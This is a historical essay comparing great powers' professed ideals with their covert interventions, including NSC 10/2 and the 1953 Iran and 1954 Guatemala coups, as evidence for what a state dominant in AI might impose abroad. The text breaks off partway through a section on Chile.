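# Professed ideals and covert practice in great-power foreign policy, and what the record suggests about a state dominant in AI

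## How to tell whether a state is exporting its ideals or its interests

Great powers usually justify their actions abroad by appealing to principle. During the Cold War, American leaders spoke of free peoples choosing their own governments, and Soviet leaders spoke of socialism and the equality of nations. Both powers also overthrew foreign governments or tried to, including some that followed the principles the intervening power professed.

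People who want one country to lead in AI often assume that the values in its constitution would then spread, so that American leadership, for example, would mean more freedom abroad. They are assuming something about a state dominant in AI, meaning one whose lead in AI lets it impose its will on other states. Such a state may never exist. But strong states have had to decide before what to impose on weaker ones, and their decisions are some evidence, though far from conclusive, of what a state dominant in AI would do. This evidence is hard to interpret because a government acting on its interests will usually claim to be acting on its ideals, and sometimes both would lead it to do the same thing.

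### What the two powers professed

A state's professed ideals are the principles it declares in its constitution, treaties and public speeches. The classic American statement is President Harry Truman's speech to Congress of March 12, 1947, in which he asked for $400 million in aid for Greece and Turkey (printed in full in the National Archives' *Truman Doctrine (1947)*). Truman contrasted a way of life based on majority rule and free elections with one based on terror and a controlled press, and said that Americans must "assist free peoples to work out their own destinies in their own way." He also condemned attempts to change the status quo by coercion or by "such subterfuges as political infiltration" as violations of the United Nations Charter.

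Truman's speech itself appealed to American interests. He argued that totalitarian regimes forced on free peoples endangered American security. He pointed to a Greek election that foreign observers had thought fair, but in Turkey's case he mentioned no election and spoke of order in the Middle East. Before the speech, Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, had won over members of Congress by arguing on strategic grounds that if Greece and Turkey fell, communism would probably spread to Iran and as far east as India.

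The Charter that Truman invoked is the founding treaty of the United Nations. Its members promise in Article 2(4) to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, and Article 1 lists the self-determination of peoples among the organization's purposes. Article 2(7) bars intervention in domestic affairs, but only by the UN itself. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970) has more detailed rules on what states may not do to each other. It prohibits states from financing or assisting activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another state's regime, and recognizes every state's right to choose its own political system. Although the Assembly presented these as principles already in the Charter, it would be a little unfair to judge the officials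 of 1953 by wording from 1970, and Truman's own words are enough to judge them by.

Soviet leaders made similar promises, above all to other socialist countries. The fullest is a government statement of October 30, 1956, reproduced in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Friendship and Co-operation Between the Soviet Union and Other Socialist States* (1956). It said that socialist countries could build their relations only on full equality, respect for sovereignty and non-interference in one another's domestic affairs. The Soviet government admitted that it had broken these principles and offered to discuss both the withdrawal of its advisers and the presence of its troops. It also expressed confidence that socialist peoples would not let "foreign and internal reactionary forces" undermine their regimes. The constitution adopted by the Supreme Soviet of the USSR (1977) also combines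 ideals with interests. Article 29 commits the country to non-intervention and to the right of peoples to decide their own destiny. Article 28 includes "the state interests of the Soviet Union" among the aims of foreign policy, and Article 30 promises "comradely mutual assistance" to other socialist countries.

Each power made promises that could conflict. The Americans promised to support free institutions abroad and also to leave other states alone, while the Soviets promised equality among nations and also the defense of socialism. An official who sends troops to rescue socialism breaks the promise of non-interference but may sincerely believe in socialism, so the broken promise does not show whether the state acted on its ideals or its interests.

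### Covert action and the people who run it

Fifteen months after Truman condemned political infiltration, the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign-policy and defense officials, authorized something very close to it. Its directive of June 18, 1948, known as NSC 10/2 and since published by the CIA (1994), is still a good guide to covert action, which is an operation abroad whose sponsor intends to keep its own role unacknowledged. The directive required planners to arrange each operation so that American responsibility was not "evident to unauthorized persons" and so that, if the operation was discovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility." This arrangement is called plausible deniability, and it lets a government deny its part without obviously lying.

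The council's list of permitted activities included propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, aid to guerrillas and underground resistance movements, and support for "indigenous anti-communist elements" in threatened countries. It excluded espionage and fighting by regular armed forces. The council cited covert activity by the Soviet Union and its allies as its reason. The word "democracy" does not appear in the directive. That omission shows little, since a three-page order about who runs an office is an unlikely place to restate national ideals, but a local group could qualify for help by opposing communism, whatever its view of elections or its other politics.

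These decisions belonged to a wider security establishment, meaning the leaders, intelligence services, armed forces and senior officials who decide and carry out a state's security policy, though popular accounts tend to attribute them to the CIA. Under NSC 10/2, the secretary of state nominated the head of the new covert office, representatives of the State and Defense Departments checked its plans, and disputes went to the National Security Council. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the admiral who directed the CIA, so disliked the restrictions in one draft that he wrote, "Let State run it." That August the State Department rejected a plan to send propaganda into Eastern Europe and Russia by weather balloon. Frank Wisner, the official who telephoned with the decision, had first discussed the plan with George Kennan, a diplomat.

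There is some dispute about why the program grew. *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare* summarizes the traditional account, in which the crises of early 1948 in Czechoslovakia and Berlin pushed the Truman administration to expand beyond limited psychological warfare. *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, a note in the State Department's documentary history, Foreign Relations of the United States, adds that diplomats thought the role too important to leave to the CIA alone and feared that the military would set up a rival office. Departments have their own interests, which may not match the nation's ideals or its security.

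### Four things a state can export

Regime change is an attempt by one state to replace another state's leaders or political system. The distinction matters because new leaders may keep the old system, and a new system may bring in leaders the sponsor dislikes. It helps to distinguish four things a powerful state can send abroad.

A powerful state can export its political system, whether that is competitive elections and independent courts or the rule of a single party. It can also export foreign-policy alignment, meaning allies, military bases and votes at the UN. A client government, which depends on a foreign power and follows its lead in foreign policy, can be a democracy, a monarchy or a junta. A powerful state can also export commercial advantage, such as oil concessions or contracts for its companies. Finally, it can export its practices of policing and secrecy, such as how to train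 riot police, keep files on dissidents or run informers. These practices spread easily because almost any government can use them.

The four can work against each other. In the early 1960s the Special Group (Counter-Insurgency), a committee of senior American officials, encouraged programs to equip police forces in developing countries. In October 1963 General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the group that American support for the Honduran Civil Guard had resulted in the overthrow of the constitutional government. He wanted a review of similar programs elsewhere. By his account, exporting policing had unintentionally destroyed part of the political system that the United States professed to be spreading.

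A confidential CIA paper of September 1948 on the end of the European colonial empires also shows concern about new states' alignment rather than their political systems. Self-determination was a professed American ideal, and the paper's analysts thought further independence inevitable. They worried that new states might lean toward Moscow, and that the United States could lose assured access to "vital bases and raw materials" in a war. Their interest in raw materials was therefore military rather than commercial. Since the same mine can have both commercial and military value, it takes documents to tell which a government had in mind.

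### The four tests

Four questions help to show which motive was at work in a given case.

1. Why did the intervening state choose this target, when other governments offended its ideals as much or more?
2. Who replaced the old government, and what did the sponsor know about them when it backed them?
3. What did officials say in private, and did it match what they said in public?
4. When ideals and interests pointed in different directions, which side won?

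In the following invented case, all the evidence suggests that a state is exporting its interests rather than its ideals. A large republic, proud of its elections, helps army officers remove the president of a small coastal country, who had won a fair vote and planned to close the republic's naval base. The officers keep the base open and cancel the next election. A dictator next door rents the republic a second base, and nobody in the republic's capital proposes removing him. Two years later, civilians in the coastal country ask the republic to press for a vote. The likely winner would close the base, and the republic sends the officers more money. When historians get the cabinet minutes, they find pages about the lease and no mention of elections except in a draft press statement.

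Real cases are rarely so neat, and the questions do not deserve equal weight. The most useful thing to look for is a conflict between ideals and interests, because evidence separates two explanations only where they predict different things. If a republic topples a hostile dictator and a friendly democrat takes over, the outcome serves both its ideals and its interests, and a historian learns almost nothing about which one drove the decision. The informative cases are those in which a government is elected but unfriendly, or friendly but unelected.

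Some scholars would say this question is already settled for the United States. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, debate the work of the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, who cataloged 64 covert and six overt American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. O'Rourke argues that Washington acted for security and looked for replacement leaders who shared its foreign-policy preferences, and that ideology and type of government were not decisive. Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers, asks why a state would bother to replace a leader if only the balance of power counts, since the new leader would face the same pressures as the old one. O'Rourke replies that policymakers believed a change of leader would change a country's conduct, and that they were often wrong. The exchange exposes a difficulty for the tests. Truman held that free governments abroad made America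 safer, and for anyone who agrees, promoting democracy is a security policy. Only a case in which a free government is inconvenient can show how much the ideal was valued for its own sake.

The other questions have weaknesses too. Private papers can overstate security motives, because security officials write for other security officials, who expect arguments about security. A paper on the "implications for US security" of decolonization was bound to dwell on bases. A successor's conduct can also mislead because, as O'Rourke points out, many leaders Washington backed broke their promises once in power. The sponsor should therefore be judged by what it knew at the time and how it behaved once it knew more.

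### Why secrecy proves little

States sometimes act covertly for their ideals, so a fifth question about whether the state hid what it was doing would not help. Suppose that the invented republic secretly buys printing presses for a banned opposition party in a country whose dictator has always been a reliable ally. Open funding would put the printers in prison. The opposition wins a free election and closes the base, and the republic withdraws its troops. This operation is as covert as the coup, but it serves the republic's ideals against its interests.

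States have several reasons for concealment that are unrelated to their aims. Michael Poznansky, who wrote a book on secrecy and regime change, argues in Lawfare that the UN Charter's ban on forcible intervention rarely stopped American leaders from intervening, but often pushed them to do so covertly, even when this jeopardized the mission, because they worried about breaking the rule openly. They would have had that worry whatever the intervention was for. Another reason is cost. According to O'Rourke, policymakers thought that secrecy lowered the odds of success moderately and the cost dramatically.

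Concealment is better evidence of what officials expected their own public to accept, which is a narrower question. When the National Security Council first gave the CIA this work in December 1947, one attraction was that the agency could spend money without producing receipts, so operations ran little risk of exposure in Washington. That secrecy was presumably meant to avoid scrutiny at home rather than to hide the operations from Moscow. *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War*, a study of American covert action against elected governments, gives democratic institutions some credit, since they may have prevented open war by forcing the executive to act covertly, though they were too weak to prevent the covert action itself.

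### A partial record

Many of the records historians would want were never written or have not been released. The National Security Council's executive secretary suggested that members might wish to return their copies of NSC 10/2 to his office. The committee that approved covert operations, known at first as the Special Group and from 1964 as the 303 Committee, approved 163 under President Kennedy and 142 under President Johnson up to February 1967. Yet the Church Committee, which investigated American intelligence for the Senate in the mid-1970s, estimated that only 14 percent of the several thousand CIA projects since 1961 had gone individually before that body or its successors. The rest were low-cost and low-risk. The senators found that even for the larger projects, authorization procedures had not always been "clear and tidy." Records of what officials said in private therefore cover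 only a small and unusual share of the projects, and the lack of a signed order does not show whether a president approved.

The famous cases are an even less representative sample. Secret uses of force were long missing from the record, as Grauer notes, and scholars studied what they could see. A coup becomes famous because it went spectacularly right or wrong, or because somebody leaked it. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to know. Scandals attract investigators, which would make the record look worse than the truth, but governments have every reason to publicize their generous acts and keep the sordid ones secret, which would make it look better. American files are also far more open than Soviet or Chinese ones, so a larger American record is not evidence that the United States intervened more. Well-known cases can show that a state was capable of something, and in many cases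 how it came to do it, but not how often it happened.

One partial remedy is to look at governments that a power left alone. O'Rourke compares Albania and Ukraine, where the United States attempted regime change early in the Cold War, with Yugoslavia, where it did not. Communists ruled all three, but Yugoslavia's government had broken with Moscow in 1948.

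## Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954: two reforming governments overthrown

In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mosaddeq, the prime minister of Iran. In June 1954 the CIA forced out Jacobo Arbenz, the elected president of Guatemala. Both men had a good constitutional claim to office and neither was a client of the United States, so these cases come closer than most to showing whether American policy followed ideals or interests.

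Mossadegh and Arbenz had each taken property from a foreign company, and both tolerated communists or worked with them. Historians have long argued about whether the United States acted for corporate profit or out of fear of communism. The motive matters because officials in Washington did not profess corporate profit as an ideal, whereas Truman had presented resistance to communism as the defense of free institutions. An official who believed that Arbenz was leading Guatemala into a Soviet-style dictatorship could have thought that overthrowing him served self-government.

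### The oil dispute and the British proposal

In 1950 Iran was the world's fourth-largest oil producer, and a British firm, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (later BP), owned and ran the whole industry. According to the historian Gregory Brew's *The Collapse Narrative* (2019), the company's royalties to Iran had lagged behind its profits and the taxes it paid in London, and most Iranians regarded it as a front for British power. In the spring of 1951 nationalists in the Majlis, Iran's parliament, put forward their leader, Mosaddeq, as prime minister. The Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, feared Mosaddeq's popularity and signed the law nationalizing the industry on May 1.

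Mosaddeq was a 69-year-old aristocrat who wanted to keep Iran out of the Cold War, and Soviet propaganda at first called him an "American puppet." When Iran nationalized its oil, Britain and the big oil companies imposed an embargo that cut the country's oil exports to zero by September 1951. Truman's officials tried to mediate. They saw Mosaddeq as a moderate alternative to the radicals then emerging in the region, according to the political scientist Mark Gasiorowski (in Mitrovich, Gasiorowski et al., *What Really Happened*, 2015). But Mosaddeq refused the American proposals, which accepted nationalization in principle but left Britain in control of the oil. Meanwhile, the CIA was running a covert operation, TPBEDAMN, against Iran's communist party, the Tudeh.

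In October 1952 Mosaddeq discovered a coup plot that Britain was backing and broke off diplomatic relations. Having lost their embassy, the British turned to Washington. On November 26 Henry Byroade, the assistant secretary of state for the region, told a superior in *Proposal to Organize a Coup d'etat in Iran* (1952) that the Foreign Office was disposed to attempt a coup and install a more "reliable" government if the Americans would cooperate. British diplomats came to discuss the idea a week later. The State Department's *British Proposal to Organize a Coup d'etat in Iran* (1952) opens with their reference to earlier talks on "combating Communism in Iran." Britain's own quarrel was about oil, and Brew thinks the British stressed the communist Tudeh Party because they knew what worried Americans, so the language recorded in even this secret memorandum may have been chosen to persuade.

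Truman's officials turned the proposal down, and the objections Brew reports were practical. Some at the State Department doubted that Western involvement would stay secret. Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the CIA, thought Mosaddeq could be thrown out, "but you will never get your own man to stick in his place." Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, told the British that Washington would keep the suggestion in mind.

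### Why Eisenhower agreed

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and did not at first want to remove Mosaddeq. At a National Security Council meeting on March 4, he said that if he had $500 million to spend in secret, he would give $100 million to Iran. A week later he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had more or less given up on an oil settlement, and in early April the administration released money for an operation. Eisenhower approved the final plan in June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1953 Overthrow of Iranian Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq*, or in early July, according to Gasiorowski.

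Brew attributes the change to what he calls a collapse narrative, a belief among American officials that Iran's economy would fail without oil revenue and that the communists would then take over. The belief had some basis. The American embassy estimated that oil had provided about 40 percent of the state budget, and it had also brought in around 60 percent of Iran's foreign exchange. But four-fifths of the economy was agricultural, the harvests of 1951 and 1952 were good, and non-oil exports were rising. According to an October 1952 estimate, the loss of oil revenue had not "seriously damaged" the economy.

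The evidence of a communist threat was also thin. The CIA had infiltrated the Tudeh, and reports at the time indicated that the party was not ready to challenge the government. But in January 1953 Allen Dulles, the secretary of state's brother and soon to be director of the CIA, and others at the agency had the intelligence estimate on Iran altered. The new text warned that if trends continued beyond the end of the year, the government's authority would break down and the Tudeh would gradually take control. According to Brew, Dulles disregarded the agency's own analysts and relied on Max Thornburg, a former oil executive who favored a right-wing strongman. The people who most strongly feared a communist takeover therefore had some say over the evidence that reached the president, though this does not show that their fear was insincere.

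The records show that American officials were as anxious to avoid a government led by Ayatollah Abu al-Qasim Kashani, a populist cleric, as one led by the Tudeh. Fear of communism alone does not easily explain this, because Kashani was not a communist. He opposed any deal with the oil companies and had called oil revenue a curse.

### August 1953

The plan required Mosaddeq to look as if he was losing control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it involved paying journalists, mullahs and politicians to denounce him as corrupt, and paying street gangs to attack public figures so that people would suspect Mosaddeq of attacking his critics. Gasiorowski reports that the CIA gave its Tehran station $1 million for operations against Mosaddeq and gave $135,000 to Fazlollah Zahedi, the retired general whom the two governments had picked as the next prime minister. Zahedi had no organization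 that could carry out a coup, so the CIA's team, under Kermit Roosevelt, assembled a network of army officers for him. The team also paid large bribes to members of parliament.

In early August Mosaddeq held a referendum on closing the parliament and rigged it. His critics emphasize this, and it is the best evidence that he was becoming a dictator. Gasiorowski replies that Mosaddeq closed the parliament because foreign agents were subverting it. Both can be true, but a state that was paying to corrupt a democracy cannot fairly cite that democracy's decay to justify its intervention.

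The plotters needed the Shah, who had the power to dismiss his prime minister. The American ambassador, Loy Henderson, had warned that the army would not take part without him, according to a CIA history released to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute in Washington. The Shah resisted for weeks, until Roosevelt threatened to go ahead without him. He then signed decrees dismissing Mosaddeq and appointing Zahedi. But on the night of August 15 Mosaddeq arrested the men sent to depose him, and the Shah fled to Baghdad. The American ambassador in Baghdad found him puzzled but not bitter toward the Americans "who had urged and planned action," and advised him never to indicate that any foreigner had played a part.

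Four days later, on the morning of August 19, crowds marched into central Tehran shouting against Mosaddeq. Army units joined them, took key buildings and attacked his house with tanks. He escaped over a garden wall and surrendered the next day. While the fighting continued, the CIA's station cabled that the overthrow was "on verge of success" and asked for $5 million so the new government could meet its payroll. The message survives in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Station in Iran to the Central Intelligence Agency* (1953) only because somebody transcribed a microfilm that no longer exists.

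### How far Iranians decided the outcome

Ray Takeyh, an Iran specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that the CIA was behind the first coup attempt but calls the second an Iranian initiative. In a passage excerpted in Mosaic's *The Myth of the CIA's Meddling in Iran's 1953 Coup* (2017), he argues that Mosaddeq's party was crumbling before Western agencies plotted against him, and that the familiar story comes mainly from Roosevelt's self-aggrandizing memoir. He points out that Washington had given up after August 15, and that the CIA's acting director told Eisenhower of an unexpectedly strong popular and military reaction against Mosaddeq. He adds that the Shah had a legal right to dismiss the prime minister, which made Mosaddeq the rebel. *Musaddiq's Spectre* notes that General Zahedi's son Ardeshir, who took part in the coup, also defends this view.

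Gasiorowski answers by listing what Roosevelt's team did between the two attempts. It hid Zahedi and other conspirators in the embassy compound and a safe house to keep them from the police, and it copied and distributed the Shah's decrees. It organized rowdy crowds on August 17 and 18, and its agents started at least some of the crowds that marched on August 19. Most of the army units involved belonged to the network the CIA had built. He also asks why Mosaddeq's domestic enemies, if they were mainly responsible, acted just when the CIA was working feverishly toward the same end and not months earlier or later.

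Malcolm Byrne's reply to Takeyh for the National Security Archive (2014) focuses on the sources. Takeyh relies on Henderson's cable of August 20, which described the uprising without mentioning any CIA activity. Henderson knew the plan in detail, but few of the cable's readers at the State Department did, and he was protecting the secret. Byrne also notes that even a newspaper friendly to Zahedi put the crowds at 7,000, much smaller than the Tudeh's marches. In his diary in October 1953, Eisenhower listed the Shah's restoration as something "we helped bring about."

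Gasiorowski and Byrne make the stronger case, though they claim less than is sometimes supposed. Washington's surprise is evidence of what headquarters expected, but very weak evidence of what its officers in Tehran were doing. Byrne thinks the CIA and Iranians were both critical to the result, and Gasiorowski admits that nobody knows how many people on the streets were acting on their own. The historian Ervand Abrahamian goes further, saying in Responsible Statecraft (2021) that the documents released in 2017 support the view that there would have been no coup without the Americans.

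The record may never settle the matter. According to *The Central Intelligence Agency and the Fall of Iranian Prime Minister* (Koch, 1998), an internal CIA history, the agency's Near East division destroyed most of its operational files in 1962 to make shelf space. The State Department's original documentary volume on the period, published in 1989, did not mention the operation. A supplementary volume on the covert side of the policy appeared in 2017, after a ten-year declassification review. Reviewers withheld ten documents entirely and cut a paragraph or more from 38 others, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*. The withheld papers included both memoranda on the British proposal, as the History News Network reported when they were later released.

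But this dispute matters less than its intensity suggests for judging what the United States was exporting. Even if Takeyh were right about August 19, the Eisenhower administration would still have planned and paid for the August 15 coup attempt, and for the same reasons.

### Oil, communism and the consortium of 1954

After the coup the United States gave Zahedi an emergency grant of $45 million and, according to Brew, used it to push him toward an oil agreement. John Foster Dulles wrote that such an agreement would require the "partial negation of Iranian nationalization." In October 1954 the Majlis ratified a contract with a consortium of foreign companies. American firms and Anglo-Iranian each received 40 percent, and Royal Dutch/Shell and a French company shared the rest. Iran kept legal ownership of its oil industry, but the companies controlled the flow of oil for the next 20 years.

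The American share of Iranian oil rose from nothing to 40 percent, which looks like a motive for the coup. Abrahamian argues that it was one, at least in the broad sense that Washington wanted to restore Western control of oil and discourage other producers from copying Iran. Brew disagrees, and his evidence from company archives counts against the idea that oil firms ordered the coup. The market was oversupplied in 1953, and none of the major companies needed Iranian oil. The administration did not consult them early that year. The American firms later suggested that the British go back to Iran alone, but the government directed them to join the consortium "in the security interest of the United States."

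This refutes the crude version of the oil theory, but I doubt it refutes Abrahamian's. Even a company with plenty of Saudi oil has good reason to fear that other countries will copy one that nationalized its industry and prospered. Eisenhower worried on March 11 that terms too favorable to Iran might disrupt concessions elsewhere.

The CIA's own account gives fear of communism as the motive for the coup. Donald Wilber, who helped plan the coup, wrote the account in March 1954, and it is now public as *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (Wilber, 1969). According to MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000), Wilber wrote that officials had concluded Iran was in real danger of falling behind the Iron Curtain. Koch attributes American policy in the Gulf to oil and the fear that instability might cost the West its access to oil. On this reading, oil and fear of communism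 were hardly separate motives. Officials wanted oil revenue to keep Iran stable and stability to keep the Soviet Union out, and they wanted the Soviet Union out partly because of the region's oil. Commercial gain did follow the coup, but that is weak evidence of why it happened. In the data that Rovner and colleagues discuss, governments installed by the United States were also no more likely than others to increase their trade with it.

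### Guatemala's land reform

Guatemala was a dictatorship until 1944, when a popular uprising opened a decade of elected government. Arbenz, a former army officer, won the presidency in 1950 by a wide margin. His main achievement was Decree 900, the land reform law of June 17, 1952, which let the state take uncultivated land from large estates and give it to peasants. It left smaller farms alone. The state compensated owners at the value they had declared for tax, in 25-year bonds paying 3 percent interest.

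This last rule hurt the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower and Guatemala's largest private landowner. The company left most of its land uncultivated as a reserve against plant disease, and had declared a low value for it for tax purposes. In 1953 and early 1954 the government expropriated several hundred thousand acres. It offered a little over $600,000 for one large tract on the Pacific coast, and in April 1954 the State Department demanded nearly $16 million for that tract on the company's behalf. The company could object with some justice that tax values had never been market values, though the government could reply that the company had chosen those values itself.

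Communists helped draft the law and carry it out. Their party was small, with four seats in Congress and none in the cabinet, but its leaders were among Arbenz's closest advisers.

Allen Dulles had wanted to act against Arbenz in 1952. State Department officials "hit the roof" at the idea, according to an account that the journalist Stephen Kinzer cites in a 2019 review of O'Rourke's book. That year the Truman administration approved an operation called PBFORTUNE, which would have armed Guatemalan exiles with the help of Anastasio Somoza, the dictator of Nicaragua. It called the operation off that autumn after word of it leaked. The administration had also attempted regime change in Albania, so Kinzer is too generous when he says that Truman refused to use covert action to overthrow governments.

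### PBSUCCESS

Eisenhower authorized a new operation, PBSUCCESS, in August 1953. The fullest account is Nick Cullather's *Secret History*, which began as a classified history that the CIA hired him to write for its staff in the early 1990s. The agency chose Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel who had led a failed revolt in 1950, and gave him money, weapons and a few hundred men in Honduras. The force was far too small to defeat the Guatemalan army. It was meant to frighten the army's officers into abandoning the president.

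A radio station called the Voice of Liberation went on the air on May 1, 1954. Its announcers claimed to be broadcasting from a hideout in the Guatemalan jungle, but they recorded the programs in Florida for transmission from outside the country. Two weeks later a ship delivered Czechoslovak weapons to Arbenz, who had bought them because the United States would not sell him any. The US government treated the shipment as proof of Soviet designs.

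Castillo Armas crossed the border around June 18 and did badly. A garrison of some 30 soldiers held off one of his columns for more than a day, and police and dockworkers beat another. The CIA's aircraft did better, dropping a few bombs and strafing towns, and the radio reported rebel columns that did not exist. As the planners wanted, the army's commanders came to believe that if they defeated Castillo Armas, the United States would send its own troops. They told Arbenz that they would not fight, and he resigned on June 27.

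Guatemalans therefore made the final decision, as Iranians had in Tehran. Zahedi's supporters had their own reasons for wanting Mosaddeq gone, but many of the Guatemalan officers deserted Arbenz because they feared the United States.

Castillo Armas was in power within two weeks. He took the vote away from illiterates, who were a majority of the population, and dissolved the political parties and the main unions. He repealed the land reform, and most of the peasants who had received land lost it. In October he confirmed himself as president in a plebiscite in which people voted aloud and he was the only candidate. Kinzer blames the coup for the civil war that later killed 200,000 people.

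### Fruit or communism

Stephen Schlesinger and Kinzer made the case against United Fruit in *Bitter Fruit* (1982). They described the company's many friends in the administration and the lobbyists and publicists it hired to persuade Congress and the press that Guatemala was going communist. In his later review, Kinzer observes that both of Allen Dulles's early targets had harmed corporations that Dulles and his brother had represented at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

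Piero Gleijeses reached a different view in *Shattered Hope* (1991), after interviewing Arbenz's widow and the former leader of the Guatemalan communists, José Manuel Fortuny. He found that Arbenz had come to sympathize with communism and trusted the party's leaders more than any other politicians. He argued that American officials exaggerated the danger but did not invent it to please a fruit company. Fortuny told him that the Americans would have overthrown the government even if Guatemala had grown no bananas. Cullather similarly found that officials regarded the company's losses as a small part of a larger threat.

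The administration's next move partly supports Gleijeses. On July 2, 1954, five days after Arbenz resigned, the Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolizing the banana trade. The suit ended in 1958 with an order that the company give up part of its business to create a competitor. A government that had staged a coup for United Fruit's shareholders would have been unlikely to sue the company. However, the administration had held the suit back while Arbenz was in office, and the company did recover its land. The suit shows that United Fruit did not control the government, but not how much the company's publicity had contributed to officials' alarm.

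The communist explanation also has a weakness. After the coup, in an operation called PBHISTORY, CIA officers went through more than 100,000 captured papers looking for proof that Moscow had controlled Arbenz's government, which they hoped would justify the coup to the world. They found a lot about Guatemalan communists acting on their own initiative, but almost no evidence of Soviet control. The Soviet Union had shown little interest in the country. This result cannot prove that officials were lying in 1953, since they may have sincerely feared Soviet control, but they acted without evidence of it.

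### Applying the four tests

Plenty of governments in 1953 offended American ideals more than these two did. Somoza, a dictator who used his control of Nicaragua to enrich his family, lent the CIA airfields. A better comparison is Bolivia, whose revolutionary government nationalized the country's largest tin mines in 1952 and passed its own land reform in 1953. The Eisenhower administration gave it aid, so taking property was evidently not enough to bring on a coup. Bolivia's leaders kept their distance from communists, which favors the anticommunist explanation. But Americans also had much less money in Bolivian mines than in Guatemalan bananas, so the comparison does not fully separate anticommunism from the protection of American investments. In Iran, Truman and Eisenhower faced the same seizure of property, but only Eisenhower approved a coup.

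The choice of successors is more revealing. Brew shows that American planners liked Zahedi for his energy and his readiness to settle the oil dispute. According to one planning paper, he would receive a draft oil agreement once he was in office. Thornburg, whose advice Allen Dulles sought, wrote that a "democratic government" was unnecessary and recommended a regime that could impose martial law and rule by decree. It was therefore no surprise when the Shah's army crushed the National Front, Mosaddeq's coalition, along with the Tudeh. In Guatemala the CIA picked a man who had already tried to take power by force. I know of no evidence that his views on elections affected the choice.

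Officials' public and private language differed in both cases, and in Iran they planned the difference. On July 22, Roosevelt asked for an official statement to be ready in advance. Byrne (2013), in *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup*, points out that the draft of August 5, two weeks before Mosaddeq fell, credited the change to "the Iranian people, under the leadership of their Shah." A State Department official also advised against any public statement linking oil to the change of government. On June 30, 1954, John Foster Dulles told Americans that Guatemalans themselves were curing the situation in their country. In private, officials talked about stability, revenue and Soviet influence. Koch writes that Washington hoped to win the Cold War in such countries through policies "promoting long term democratization." Some officials no doubt did hope so, but that hope is hard to find in the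 planning papers for Iran.

In both cases, policymakers chose interests over ideals when the two conflicted. A defender of the operations can reply that there was no real conflict, because a communist government would have abolished elections anyway and a temporary strongman was the lesser evil. This reply has some force for the months before each coup. Mosaddeq was ruling more and more by emergency powers, and Arbenz's friends in the communist party did not value competitive elections for their own sake.

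The reply is much weaker for the years after the coups. By 1955 the Tudeh was broken and Guatemala's communists were in exile, in prison or in hiding. If the United States had tolerated strongmen only because of the emergency, it could then have made its aid depend on free elections. It had already used aid to get an oil agreement from Iran. The Shah stayed in power with American support until the revolution of 1978–79, and Castillo Armas received tens of millions of dollars before a guard shot him in 1957. Some officials had stopped believing that the ideal applied. In October 1962 Robert Komer, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote of the Iranians, "They don't have what it takes to run a country themselves."

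## Chile from 1964 to 1973: action against an elected president

In Iran and Guatemala, American officials could tell themselves that constitutional government was already breaking down. They had much less reason to think so in Chile, where constitutional rule had lasted without a break since 1932. Salvador Allende, a Marxist running for president for the fourth time, came first in the election of September 1970. That month, President Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to organize a coup to keep Allende out of office. Allende then won the vote in Chile's Congress that the constitution required, and the following February Nixon told the American Congress that the new government's legitimacy was "not in question."

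The Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a Senate staff report based on the files of the CIA and other agencies, is the best source on what the CIA spent. From 1963 to 1973 the agency spent about $8 million on election propaganda and political parties, $4.3 million on the media and other propaganda, and $900,000 on unions, students, women's groups and business associations. It spent less than $200,000 on promoting a coup, so spending is a poor measure of how much an operation mattered. The dollar figures also understate how much the CIA could buy in Chile, where black-market dealers often paid five times the official rate for dollars.

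### The election of 1964

In the 1960s Chile was the showcase of the Alliance for Progress, President Kennedy's program of aid to reforming governments in Latin America, which he hoped would prevent another revolution like Cuba's. The United States favored the reformer Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat who ran against Allende in 1964. The CIA spent more than $2.6 million to support Frei and paid for over half of his campaign without telling him. It also ran what the Senate staff called a "scare campaign," which used images of Soviet tanks and Cuban firing squads and was directed especially at women.

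At a hearing recorded in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the staff calculated that if a foreign government had spent as much per head on the American election of 1964 as the CIA spent on Chile's that year, it would have spent about $60 million. Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater together spent $25 million.

Frei won with about 56 percent of the vote. A CIA study concluded that American help had given him a majority rather than a plurality, so he would probably have become president without it.

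Two months before the vote, Chile's military chiefs proposed a coup if Allende won, and the CIA's station chief told them that the United States was absolutely opposed. The refusal may have reflected respect for the constitution, but American officials also expected their candidate, Frei, to win, so they gave up little by refusing. Frei was a democrat and friendly to the United States, and supporting him served both American ideals and American interests. He had some freedom of action. He opened relations with the Soviet Union as soon as he took office and resumed trade with Cuba in 1969, and the Americans continued to subsidize his party's candidates.

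### Track I and Track II

In the 1970 election, the CIA spent up to $1 million on "spoiling" operations against Allende's coalition, Popular Unity, but did not directly back any of his rivals. The CIA estimated that Cuba gave Allende's campaign about $350,000 and that the Soviet Union added an unknown amount.

The security establishment was divided over whether to intervene. At a meeting in December 1969, a State Department official said that an Allende victory would not be the same as a communist one. Edward Korry, the ambassador to Chile, replied that for practical purposes Washington had to treat it as the same. A month later, as Korry reported in his *Backchannel Message* to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, the department's officials argued again for staying out. At a meeting on August 19, 1970, Kissinger asked the CIA for a plan specifying what orders would go out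 on September 5, the day after the election, and to whom, according to the History News Network's *U.S. Covert Intervention in Chile*.

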